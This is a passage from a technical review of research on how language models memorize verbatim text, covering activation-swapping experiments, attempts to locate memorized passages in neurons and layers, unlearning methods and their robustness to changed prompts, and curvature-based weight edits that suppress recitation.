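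This experiment can't show that general language ability produced the word "much". The model might have memorized the sentence as a chain in which each word triggers the next, in which case swapping activations in the prompt would give the same result. General language ability is a plausible explanation here because "thank you very much" is such a common phrase, but many memorized sentences don't end in a stock phrase.

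The swaps had their main effect in the middle layers, where activations tend to represent meaning more than exact wording. This suggested that prompts with a similar meaning might produce the same text, and some did. The 6.9-billion-parameter model gave the original continuation when the researchers renamed the couple Weasley and had them "residing at four Privet Drive", but not when they kept the Dursleys and changed "proud" to "glad". Overall, similar wording made recall more likely than random substitutions did.

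### Moving activations from one model to the other

A second intervention uses the control model to separate general ability from what the treatment model learned from the passages. The researchers run both models on the same prompt, copy activations from the treatment model into the control model, and check whether the control model produces the memorized tokens. Activations from one network are usually meaningless in another, but these two models share a starting checkpoint and almost all their later training. When the researchers copied the activations from the last layer, the control model produced the correct next token 85 percent of the time.

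The researchers ran this test on models with 160 million parameters, using 2,000 tokens from 120 recalled sequences. The control model predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly on its own. The treatment model needed no memory of the passage to produce those tokens, so the researchers excluded them from the rest of the analysis.

For the other tokens, they tested each attention and feed-forward component separately. Take the feed-forward block in one layer. The researchers measured how often the control model produced the memorized token under three conditions:

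- The block received the control model's own input (p_none).
- The block received the treatment model's input but still used the control model's weights (p_in).
- The researchers replaced the block's output with the treatment model's output (p_out).

They then calculated

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

If the three rates were, hypothetically, 10, 40 and 60 percent, R would be 30/50, or 60 percent. The control model's block would have 60 percent of the effect of its counterpart, even though the control model had never trained on the passage. An R near zero would mean that the token depended on changes that training on the passage had made to the block's weights.

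Most components scored above 50 percent. The exceptions were all in the lower layers, where the control model's weights still scored around 30 percent in two feed-forward blocks and two sets of attention heads. Huang and colleagues think these components probably store some of the memorized information, and studies using other methods also point to the lower layers.

A high score doesn't rule out local storage, because the control model's block receives input from the treatment model that may already contain information retrieved by earlier layers. For example, a block in layer 8 could score well just by passing along a word that layer 3 had supplied. The test shows that the models share mechanisms for turning such information into text, but not how narrowly the information is stored. It also measures only one token at a time. No swap at a single component could make the control model produce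 four memorized tokens in a row, so the information needed for a longer stretch must be spread over several tokens or components.

The researchers also trained models with some of their weights frozen. A model that could change only its feed-forward blocks still memorized about 40 tokens of a passage when the passage appeared often enough in training, roughly 80 percent as many as a model with no frozen weights. It used attention patterns it had already learned from other text. When the passage appeared less often, the model memorized little or nothing, so memorizing with old attention patterns takes more frequent repetition.

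### Changed prompts recover unlearned passages

If many prompts can lead a model to the same text, an unlearning method might block one prompt and leave the others working. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model that also trained on the Pile. They applied three unlearning methods to 90 passages the model had memorized: gradient ascent; sparse fine-tuning, which adjusted only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients; and neuron pruning, which switched off 0.1 percent of the neurons.

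They then tried about 1,000 variations of each 50-token prompt. Some cut off the beginning of the prompt or added up to 20 more tokens of the passage. Others replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows the average number of tokens that the unlearned models reproduced exactly, with the variation between passages after the ± sign. For the changed prompts, it uses only the best result for each passage.

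| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Shortened or extended prompt | Similar word substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 ± 18 | 35 ± 15 | 31 ± 21 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 ± 20 | 36 ± 16 | 34 ± 21 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 ± 4 | 14 ± 8 | 11 ± 10 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, changing the prompt raised the share of passages the model reproduced in full from 22 to 56 percent. Pruning resisted these changes better, but the pruned model often lapsed into repetitive text. In one example, it answered the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet by repeating a saying about travel. When the prompt included a few more lines, it reproduced the rest of the memorized excerpt exactly.

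The averages exaggerate how much the changed prompts helped. The best of 1,000 attempts will usually beat a single attempt, and the extended prompts included part of the text that the model was supposed to forget. The study also had no reference model that had never been trained on the passages to show how many tokens a model could guess. Even with the original prompt, the models reproduced 22 percent of the passages in full, so two of the methods hadn't worked very well to begin with.

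But guessing can't explain some of the cases. One passage contained a 64-digit hexadecimal code, and the prompt ended after the first 8 digits. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model got part of the code wrong. When the researchers changed a few characters much earlier in the prompt, the model wrote out the other 56 digits perfectly. The code must still have been in its weights, and unlearning had only suppressed it for one version of the prompt. A developer who tests an unlearned model only on the prompts used for unlearning could easily miss this.

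### How far the reconstruction account holds

Huang and colleagues conclude that a model recalls a passage partly by reconstructing it, using memorized information about some of the tokens and filling in the rest with its general language ability. They argue that memorization is so entangled with this ability that memorized text will be very difficult to remove without harming the model. Biderman and colleagues accept this as an explanation of why unlearning often lowers a model's overall quality.

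The first half of the conclusion has better support than the second. The control model predicted a quarter of the tokens by itself, and most of its components could perform much of the function of their counterparts. But sharing components doesn't prove that removal must cause damage, because two passages could rely on the same components and still depend on different, removable information. The hexadecimal code is a useful limiting case because general ability can't supply random digits, so the model had to store them all.

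The experiments were also small, and larger models may store passages differently. Most of the work on internal activations used a 160-million-parameter model, although the researchers repeated the first set of swaps on 50 sequences in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and saw similar patterns. The insertion experiments used only Pythia models and at most 100 passages, whereas *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a pair of 3-billion-parameter models trained with 12 groups of 2,810 book excerpts.

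Later work by Liu and colleagues supports the idea that a model can assemble an exact passage from incomplete information. They trained models on many corrupted copies of texts that were about 1,000 characters long and too recent for the models to have seen. A model with only 500 million parameters learned to write out the original even when about half of the tokens in every copy were replaced at random. It mostly failed when each copy contained just one short fragment surrounded by random tokens. Their retraining experiment shows the limits of reconstruction, since they found no deleted passage that the new model had completed through creative generalization rather than from near-copies or simple patterns.

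Dentan and colleagues agree that models fill gaps between memorized tokens, but they doubt that models use a general ability to do so. In the largest Pythia model, recalled text depended most on attention in the top layers, where each token drew on the few tokens just before it. Text the model hadn't memorized depended more on the middle layers. If recall and ordinary writing rely on partly different layers, memorization might be easier to remove than Huang and colleagues expect. This evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers only classified attention patterns and didn't disable any layers or examine the feed-forward blocks.

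Models may also use one mechanism to start a memorized passage and another to continue it. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* looked for the connections behind each step in GPT-Neo 125M, the model from the unlearning test. Disrupting 141 connections involved in starting a passage, 0.43 percent of the total, also mostly stopped the model from continuing one, and its accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97 to about 13 percent. Disrupting connections used only for continuing a passage had much less effect on starting one. This resembles the difference between "thank" and "much" in the *Harry Potter* example. The study suggests that a small circuit triggers recall while the text is stored more widely through the model, and it recommends aiming safeguards at the trigger. However, disabling the trigger would only suppress the text, which would remain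 stored in the model.

The most direct challenge comes from *Don't Forget!*, which stopped Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from reciting a sample of memorized passages by setting a tiny share of their weights to zero. The models' predictions on other text barely changed, which seems to contradict the claim that memorization is too entangled to remove cleanly. But the paper acknowledges that the effects on the models' robustness and other predictions remain unclear. It also measured recall only with the passages' original openings. Without a test on changed prompts, it can't show whether the zeroed weights held the passages or only helped the models respond to those openings.

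## The search for neurons and layers that hold a memorized passage

Since at least 2023, researchers have found small sets of neurons, weights and attention heads that a model needs to recite memorized passages. Developers could remove a passage by switching off a few neurons if the model used those neurons only for that passage, but the sets for different passages overlap. Studies also disagree about which layers matter. Even if researchers correctly locate a passage, developers may not know where to intervene to remove it.

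### Hiding sentences in chosen neurons

A method for locating a memory is hard to check, because nobody knows where the memory is. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences that their models had never seen, each defining something that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence they made a fresh copy of a model, picked 1 or 0.1 percent of its feed-forward neurons at random, and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the copy had memorized the sentence. They then counted how many of the chosen neurons each localization method found.

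Researchers have compared five methods for finding the neurons that hold a memorized passage. The simplest ranks neurons by how strongly they contribute while the model recites the passage. A second switches off one neuron at a time and records how much the loss rises. A third, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients as the neurons' activations rise from zero to their normal values. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. They train a mask that scales each neuron's activation, so that the model keeps reciting the passage with as few active neurons as possible.

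The two mask methods did best. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a sentence hidden in 0.1 percent of the neurons, the top 0.5 percent chosen by Hard Concrete included 82 percent of those neurons. The method can therefore find a compact memory if there is one, but ordinary memories may not be compact, since normal training can change every weight in the model.

The second test therefore used passages that models had memorized in their original training: 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers switched off the neurons that each method selected for one passage. They measured how many tokens of that passage the model still predicted correctly and how well it retained the other passages. The table gives the results for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with 0.5 percent of the neurons switched off in every layer except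 the lowest. Accuracy was near 100 percent before any neurons were switched off.

| How the researchers chose the neurons | Drop on the target passage (points) | Drop on other memorized passages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Strength of contribution | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| At random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every method did far better than chance, but none removed a passage cleanly, and the two that erased the most also did the most damage to other passages. Switching off the neurons for one passage often hurt the model's recall of related ones. In GPT2-XL, this happened between different mailing addresses, and among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether Hard Concrete was imprecise or the model used the same neurons for related texts. They found web pages that collect famous quotations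 from different poems and books, so the model may have learned some of these texts together.

The memories also seemed to be spread over many layers. Switching off 0.1 percent of the neurons in every GPT2-XL layer except the lowest disables about 300 neurons. When the researchers instead switched off 300 neurons in a single layer, the model forgot much less of the target passage. The only exception was a layer near the bottom, where switching them off damaged the model's memory of every passage.

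### An attention head that responds to rare words

Chang and colleagues looked only at feed-forward neurons. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) also covers the attention heads of GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers. The researchers compared 442 paragraphs that the model continued exactly for 50 tokens with 12,422 that it got wrong within the first 11. For each group they computed the gradients, which are largest for the weights that most affect the model's predictions. The gradients for memorized paragraphs were more concentrated in the lower layers. One attention head near the bottom of the model stood out and attended mostly to rare, distinctive words such as "Washington" and "Subscribe".

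Some words in a prompt may work as cues for a memorized passage. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" with a random token reduced the model's exact continuation from 50 tokens to 5, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. Most changes to a prompt had a smaller effect, and memorized paragraphs were on average harder to disrupt than others.

To test whether the high-gradient weights mattered, Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to forget memorized paragraphs while keeping its other continuations the same. They trained only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients. After 10 steps, the model had forgotten more of the memorized text, with less damage to its other continuations, than when they trained every weight, while training a random 0.1 percent didn't work.

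This is good evidence that the selected weights help the model recite the text, but weaker evidence that they hold it. Huang and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning used much the same method on the same model, and changed prompts still recovered many of the passages. The choice of paragraphs also matters, because Dentan and colleagues found that 54 percent of this dataset was computer code, whose strict syntax makes the next token easier to predict. The lower layers may therefore have stood out partly because they handle predictable text.

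### Splitting each change in loss into three factors

The studies so far looked at finished models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* instead follows passages through training to see when and where a model learns them. A training step changes the loss on a passage slightly, and the total change is a sum of contributions. Each example in the batch makes one. Another comes from weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The researchers split each contribution into three factors:

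change in loss = − sensitivity × size of update × alignment

Sensitivity is the length of the passage's gradient, averaged over the step, and measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights. The size of the update is how far that contribution moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the direction the weights move and the direction that would most reduce the loss on the passage. It ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite direction).

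If the sensitivity is 2, the size of the update is 0.01 and the alignment is 0.3, the loss on the passage falls by their product, 0.006. If the alignment were −0.3, the loss would rise by the same amount, and the model would have forgotten a little of the passage. At an alignment of zero, even a large update would leave the loss unchanged. The researchers can also calculate each layer's contribution separately, which shows where in the model the learning happens.

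They applied this to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using four groups of 32 sequences. The final model had memorized two of the groups: "recited" sequences, which appeared more than five times in the training data, and "recollected" sequences, which appeared five times or fewer. The other two groups were controls with matching numbers of copies that the model hadn't memorized. The researchers excluded code and text with repeating patterns.

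The researchers simulated the updates by inserting the sequences into a batch of other training text at each saved checkpoint and calculating what a training step would have done. They didn't search for the steps at which a model had actually trained on each sequence. They had to leave out momentum, the part of an update that carries over from earlier steps, because the Pythia developers never released the data needed to reconstruct it. Both simplifications could bias the results.

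### When memorized passages separate from the rest

In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average loss on recited sequences had separated from that of the control groups by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences by step 1,000. Both points fall within the first 1 percent of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80 percent of the tokens in the memorized sequences, nearly twice the share for the controls. Its score on a basic grammar test was only then levelling off, so it had memorized much of this text while still learning the language.

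This makes it possible to predict early which sequences a model will memorize. At step 10,000, a simple classifier using only the loss identified the memorized sequences with 84.4 percent accuracy, and adding the factors from the decomposition raised this to 90.6 percent. The gain was larger in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, from 77.3 to 88.3 percent. But the test used only 128 sequences, half of them memorized, and the researchers say calculating these factors for a whole training dataset would be infeasible.

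### Why repeated passages need repair

Models learned more from each exposure to a memorized sequence than from each exposure to a control. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the alignment between a sequence and the update it caused was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls.

The model also forgot more of the recited sequences between exposures. From step 256 onward, training on other text and weight decay both tended to undo what it had learned about them. Each new copy had to repair this damage, which was concentrated in the lowest four layers, where the sequences were also most sensitive to change. The other updates did less damage in larger models, which may be one reason these models memorize more.

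For the recollected sequences, the average alignment with updates from other text was near zero. This explains how a model can retain a rare passage, but not why it memorizes one rare passage and not another. Updates from other text mostly didn't interfere with the control sequences either, so a lack of interference isn't enough for memorization. The selection of sequences may also exaggerate how well rare memories last, because the recollected group includes only sequences that the finished model could recite and leaves out any rare passages that it learned and later forgot.

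The need for repair is consistent with Dentan and colleagues' evidence that rare passages aren't a separate kind of memory. A model might well need constant repetition to retain one passage but not to retain another, yet reproduce both in the same way.

### Switching off a small share of the weights

The researchers then tested whether the weights they had identified were necessary for recitation. They ranked the weights by how much each had helped reduce the loss on the memorized sequences, set the top-ranked ones to zero and counted how many sequences the model could still recite. They left out the input embeddings, which turn tokens into activations, because changes to them damaged the model's other predictions as quickly as they damaged its recitation.

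Zeroing one weight in 5,000 nearly stopped the 1-billion-parameter model from reciting the sequences when the rankings were based on only the first 2,000 steps, and one in 50,000 was enough with rankings from later in training. The smaller interventions raised the loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1.

In the decomposition, learning of the memorized sequences was strongest in the feed-forward blocks of the lower layers, but most of the weights that stopped recitation when zeroed were in attention layers. The feed-forward blocks may hold more of the text while attention helps retrieve it. If so, zeroing the attention weights would only block access to the passage.

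The researchers also found that disabling one head in the lowest layer was enough to disrupt recitation in models of up to 1 billion parameters, which is similar to Stoehr and colleagues' result in a small model. Only 5 of the 32 recited sequences and 1 of the 32 recollected ones remained recitable. But disabling the head also raised the loss on the control sequences by about 0.25, which lowered the typical probability of a correct token by about a fifth. The same search found no such head in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more, which suggests that developers can't count on finding a single crucial head in a large model.

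### Bypassing attention in the highest layers

*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) points to the other end of the model. The researchers bypassed the attention in one layer at a time by making every token attend only to itself. The layer's feed-forward block kept working, but the layer could no longer move information between tokens. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, using about 15,000 memorized sequences for each model family.

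Bypassing attention in the lower layers made the models write incoherent text. Bypassing it in the top quarter of the layers greatly reduced recitation and barely changed scores on most benchmarks. Scores fell less on reasoning tests than on tests of language understanding. The effect on recitation was weaker in larger models. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the higher layers is mainly responsible for memorization.

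Their own mathematics suggests a less interesting explanation. They show that, for the last token of the prompt, bypassing attention in a layer changes the output of that layer by at most

(1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − α) + an approximation error

where ‖W‖ measures how strongly the feed-forward block can amplify a change, M is the largest difference between the last token's activations and those of any other token, and α is the share of attention that the last token already pays to itself. If α is 1, the token was attending only to itself anyway and the bypass changes nothing. Each later layer can amplify the change, so a bypass near the bottom can cause much larger changes in the final output than one near the top. (These are upper limits, so they don't prove that it always does.)

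A bypass near the top of the model might stop recitation only because it disturbs the model slightly. One wrong token is enough to fail an exact-match test, while small errors matter less in ordinary writing and multiple-choice questions. The researchers also found that the number of matching tokens fell, but they compared the texts position by position, so one extra word early on would shift everything after it and give a nearly perfect copy a low score. A measure that allows insertions and deletions would help to settle the question.

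### Why the methods point to different layers

Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of memorized text. Dentan and colleagues linked recalled text to attention in the highest layers, but found that text the model could mostly guess relied on the lower ones. This could explain why Stoehr and colleagues, whose dataset was more than half code, found an attention head near the bottom, and why Menta and colleagues could disrupt recitation by intervening near the top.

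This explanation can't easily account for the results of *Don't Forget!*, which excluded code and repeating text and still found most of the learning in the lower layers. But Dentan and colleagues studied attention while the model recites, whereas *Don't Forget!* studied the weights that change while it learns. A model could store a passage mainly in its lower layers and use attention in the higher ones to turn what it retrieves into exact words. This would also be consistent with Huang and colleagues' state-swapping experiments, in which the components that depended most on training with the passage were all in lower layers.

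The studies also used different models. Stoehr and colleagues studied one with 125 million parameters, and both the single-head result and the effect of bypassing attention weakened or disappeared as models got larger. All these studies used older open models, mostly from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, because researchers can search their training data. None of them shows where a current commercial model stores memorized text.

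Some of the methods are also unreliable. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested four of them on a simpler kind of memorization. They trained small 12-layer models on text classification tasks in which 15 percent of the labels were wrong, so that the models had to memorize the errors. In a control experiment, they let the mislabelled examples change only two layers, then checked whether each method could identify them. Replacing layers with ones from a model trained on the correct labels worked almost perfectly, as did retraining layers on correctly labelled examples. The gradient-based method ranked a correct layer first only a little over 60 percent of the time, and in Pythia it was barely better than guessing.

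This is a reason for caution about Stoehr and colleagues' study and *Don't Forget!*, which both rely on gradients. But the two studies use gradients in different ways, and each also confirmed that changing the selected weights affects recitation.

When Dankers and Titov trained every layer on the mislabelled examples, no single layer held the errors. Changing one layer usually undid less than 15 percent of the memorization, and in the two tasks they describe in most detail, undoing all of it required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Changing early layers generally worked better. The researchers think each layer moves a mislabelled example a little further toward its wrong label, so the process is easier to stop near the start. Changing an early layer can therefore make it look important even if later layers contribute just as much. The same could be true of memorized passages, although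 a wrong label is much simpler than a paragraph of text.

### Locating a fact doesn't show where to edit it

This work would still be useful for unlearning if locating facts more accurately led to better edits. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and located each fact by causal tracing. For example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighboring layers at a time, and the layers that recover most of the probability seem to store the fact.

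They also edited each fact at nine layers with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Edits generally did not work better at the layers where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

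Tracing could fail this test somewhat easily with ROME, because ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tried except the last, leaving little variation to explain. But the result held with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and when the goal was to erase a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these combinations, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

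Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually from layer to layer, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. That may be good enough for correcting an outdated fact, but it is a problem for unlearning hazardous knowledge, because if an edit overrides a fact stored elsewhere, the original probably remains in the weights. Changing a model's answer is therefore poor evidence that the edit reached the place where the model stores the fact.

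Chang and colleagues switched neurons off instead of training them because training almost any part of a model can change its answer. Switching neurons off gives the researcher much less freedom, so it should stop the model from reciting a passage only if those neurons matter to it. Even a success shows only that the neurons are necessary for recitation.

Later work extends the finding from editing to unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes controlled experiments where changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions thought to hold the knowledge. Stoehr and colleagues, by contrast, had no success with random weights, possibly because they changed only 0.1 percent of the weights for 10 steps. Changing a larger region or training for longer might be enough to suppress almost anything. *LACUNA* (2026) also cites evidence that targeting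 the located weights doesn't cause unlearning to succeed. It adds that checking one localization method against another shows only whether they agree, which is why some researchers now build models in which they know in advance where the knowledge is stored.

How much a model's memories overlap may matter more than where they are. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. All three methods tested could remove unwanted knowledge with less damage to wanted knowledge when the model kept the two more separate. Overlap may also have been the problem with the mailing addresses in GPT2-XL. Hard Concrete found neurons that the model needed for one address, but if it needed them for other addresses too, deleting them would have damaged those addresses however accurately the neurons were located.

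## Separating memorized text from reasoning by the curvature of the loss

When a model uses the same neurons for several passages, switching them off to remove one passage damages the others. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire asked whether memorized text in general depends on a certain kind of direction in the weights. They did not look for the neurons behind a particular passage. A direction is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions, so it needn't correspond to any neuron or layer. Deleting the directions they identified stopped a 7-billion-parameter model from reciting most of its memorized test passages, but the model also lost much of its arithmetic ability and many facts.

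### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Curvature measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in one direction. Training has already brought the loss close to a low point, so for a small move of length t, roughly

rise in loss = ½ × curvature × t²

If t is 0.1, a curvature of 2 raises the loss by 0.01, which hardly matters, while a curvature of 200 raises it by 1. With an increase of 1, a model that had given every token of a memorized passage a probability of 0.98 would give each about 0.36, and would probably soon write a wrong token.

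Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorized example has high curvature, because the model fits the example so exactly that a small change to the weights spoils the fit. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators, although it measures curvature with respect to the model's input instead of its weights. Two generators trained on the CelebA collection of faces had higher curvature than two trained on ImageNet photographs. The CelebA generators also had memorization scores of about 23 and 40 percent, compared with 0.1 percent or less for the ImageNet generators.

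Merullo and colleagues deleted the flattest directions, although the directions used for a memorized passage are sharply curved on that passage. They had averaged the curvature over a large sample of text, which reverses the ranking. Suppose a model uses one direction for a single passage out of 10,000, with a curvature of 200 on that passage and zero on the rest. The average is 0.02. A direction with a curvature of 2 on every passage has an average of 2, a hundred times higher. Directions that the model uses for memorizing single passages therefore look flatter on average than those it uses for grammar or reasoning.

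*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* partly supports this picture. In its experiments, training on other text hardly disturbed the rare memorized passages but did disturb the frequently repeated ones, so the model can't have been using those directions only for the repeated passages.

### Splitting a weight matrix

A feed-forward block contains several weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn incoming activations into outgoing ones. Each matrix can be written as a sum of simple components. Each component responds to one pattern in the incoming activations by adding one pattern to the output.

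To rank the components exactly, the researchers would need a curvature value for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ values for a model with 7 billion weights. They used a standard approximation called K-FAC instead. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from November 2025, describes the procedure in outline. The researchers run the model on a random sample of its training text and record the activations that enter each matrix and the gradients on its output side. They then estimate

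curvature of a component ≈ strength of its input pattern × sensitivity of the loss to its output pattern

and set the components with the lowest curvature to zero. This requires no forget set, though the researchers did use some known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how heavily. In the 7-billion-parameter model they chose three neighboring layers in the upper half.

In one layer of the unedited model, memorized text used the flatter directions more than other text did. The flattest half of the input patterns was 23 percent more active on memorized text, and the most curved tenth was 26 percent more active on other text. Because these are differences of degree, deleting the flat components will also delete something the model uses for other purposes.

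### Recitation before and after the edit

The researchers compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, the best of 17 methods for reducing memorization that Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) tested in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*. BalancedSubnet learns a mask that keeps or zeroes each weight. It looks for weights whose removal raises the loss on a forget set, with a penalty for choosing weights the model needs for other text.

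That penalty greatly limits the rise in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, BalancedSubnet reduced the share of known memorized passages that the model could recite from 89.3 to 6.5 percent and raised perplexity from 19.5 to 22.7. A version without the penalty cut recitation to 3.2 percent but raised perplexity to 29.4.

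Merullo and colleagues tested both methods on OLMo 2 7B. They collected 1,000 passages that the model had memorized from Dolma, a public collection of training text. They used half of these to train BalancedSubnet and choose the settings for the curvature edit, and kept the other half for testing. A second test used 512 memorized historical quotations that were not used to tune either method. The table also includes a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits each matrix into components using only the weights and drops the weakest ones.

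| Edit | Dolma passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed passages similar to the ones in its forget set but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit suppressed both and raised perplexity by about the same amount. When given the opening of a memorized passage, the model edited with BalancedSubnet often repeated the word "measure", while the model with the curvature edit usually wrote something coherent.

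The figure for quotations is less certain than that for Dolma, because each test covered only the last eight tokens, and a model can sometimes predict eight tokens without having memorized them. Exact matching also misses near-copies. When the researchers allowed edits to up to a quarter of the tokens, about 24 percent of the quotations still counted as recited. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the edited model wrote "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they", which is the original text with "London" added.

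SVD did nearly as well as the curvature edit without using any text to measure curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest this may be because the strongest components of a matrix happen to line up with the most common input patterns, but they didn't test this directly. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 28 percent of the quotations after the curvature edit and 40 percent after SVD. The results are good evidence that recitation depends on weak or rarely used parts of the weights, but weaker evidence that developers have to measure curvature to find those parts.

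Merullo and colleagues also repeated Huang and colleagues' test with shortened and extended prompts. These prompts raised the average length of exact recall from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 for BalancedSubnet. Merullo and colleagues consider this more robust than gradient ascent, for which Huang and colleagues found an increase from 19 to 35 tokens in a different model. The absolute increases are smaller, but changing the prompt roughly doubled the amount of text recovered in all three cases.

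### From recitation to reasoning

Many of a language model's abilities fall between reciting a passage and reasoning about a new problem. Merullo and colleagues ran the edited model on standard benchmarks to see which abilities depended on the deleted components. It kept 95 to 106 percent of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on "open-book" questions, where the prompt includes the relevant source. It kept 74 to 86 percent on "closed-book" questions, which it must answer from memory, 66 to 74 percent on most of the mathematics tests, and 3 to 16 percent on memorized text.

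The table shows accuracy on some of the individual tests.

| Test | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Trivia, with a source in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Mathematical word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
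| Judging statements about sports | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Performance on multistep arithmetic fell to about 40 percent of its original level, a much larger drop than the range for mathematics suggests. BalancedSubnet preserved facts and arithmetic better but did more damage to some other abilities.

In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and both wrote down the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260, but the edited model answered 220 because the edit had disrupted its addition while leaving its reasoning intact.

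It isn't clear why arithmetic suffers so much, and Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate. The model may have memorized many small sums, or it might calculate with precise, specialized mechanisms that ordinary text rarely requires. Low curvature only shows that little of the sampled text depends on a component, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The edit also affected recall of some facts more than others. The edited model's accuracy barely changed on well-known relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on the chief executives of companies. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate, because the researchers took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

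A simple mathematical model helps explain why useful but rare information disappears along with the memorized text. It comes from Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. A linear predictor learns from n examples, using r useful features and d random ones that it can exploit only to memorize errors. If each random feature has a variance of 1, a useful feature stands out from them only if its variance is above

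1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 2,500 random features and n − r equal to 10,000, the threshold is 1.5. An edit that discards the random features will also discard useful features below that threshold. A language model is far more complicated, but it could lose a rarely mentioned fact in the same way.

### Images with the wrong labels

Language tests can't cleanly separate memorization from general ability, so Merullo and colleagues also trained image classifiers on ImageNet photographs after replacing 10 percent of the labels with random ones, which the classifiers could only memorize. Before the edit, the main model gave the random label for 81.6 percent of these images and the correct label for 10.5 percent. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5 percent and the correct label for 66.5 percent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

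These results are stronger evidence than the drop in recitation, because damage alone wouldn't make a classifier more accurate. The model could already work out correct answers that the memorized errors had been hiding. The curvature edit also did better than SVD, which recovered 58.9 percent of the correct labels and barely improved accuracy on new images.

Bernstein and colleagues provide the closest thing to a replication. Their networks were small, so they calculated each layer's curvature exactly instead of relying on K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 most curved directions in the first layer, the classifier stayed nearly as accurate on the ordinary pictures but gave fewer than 30 percent of the noise images their memorized labels. In the last layer, the same procedure couldn't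 separate the ordinary pictures from the noise at all.

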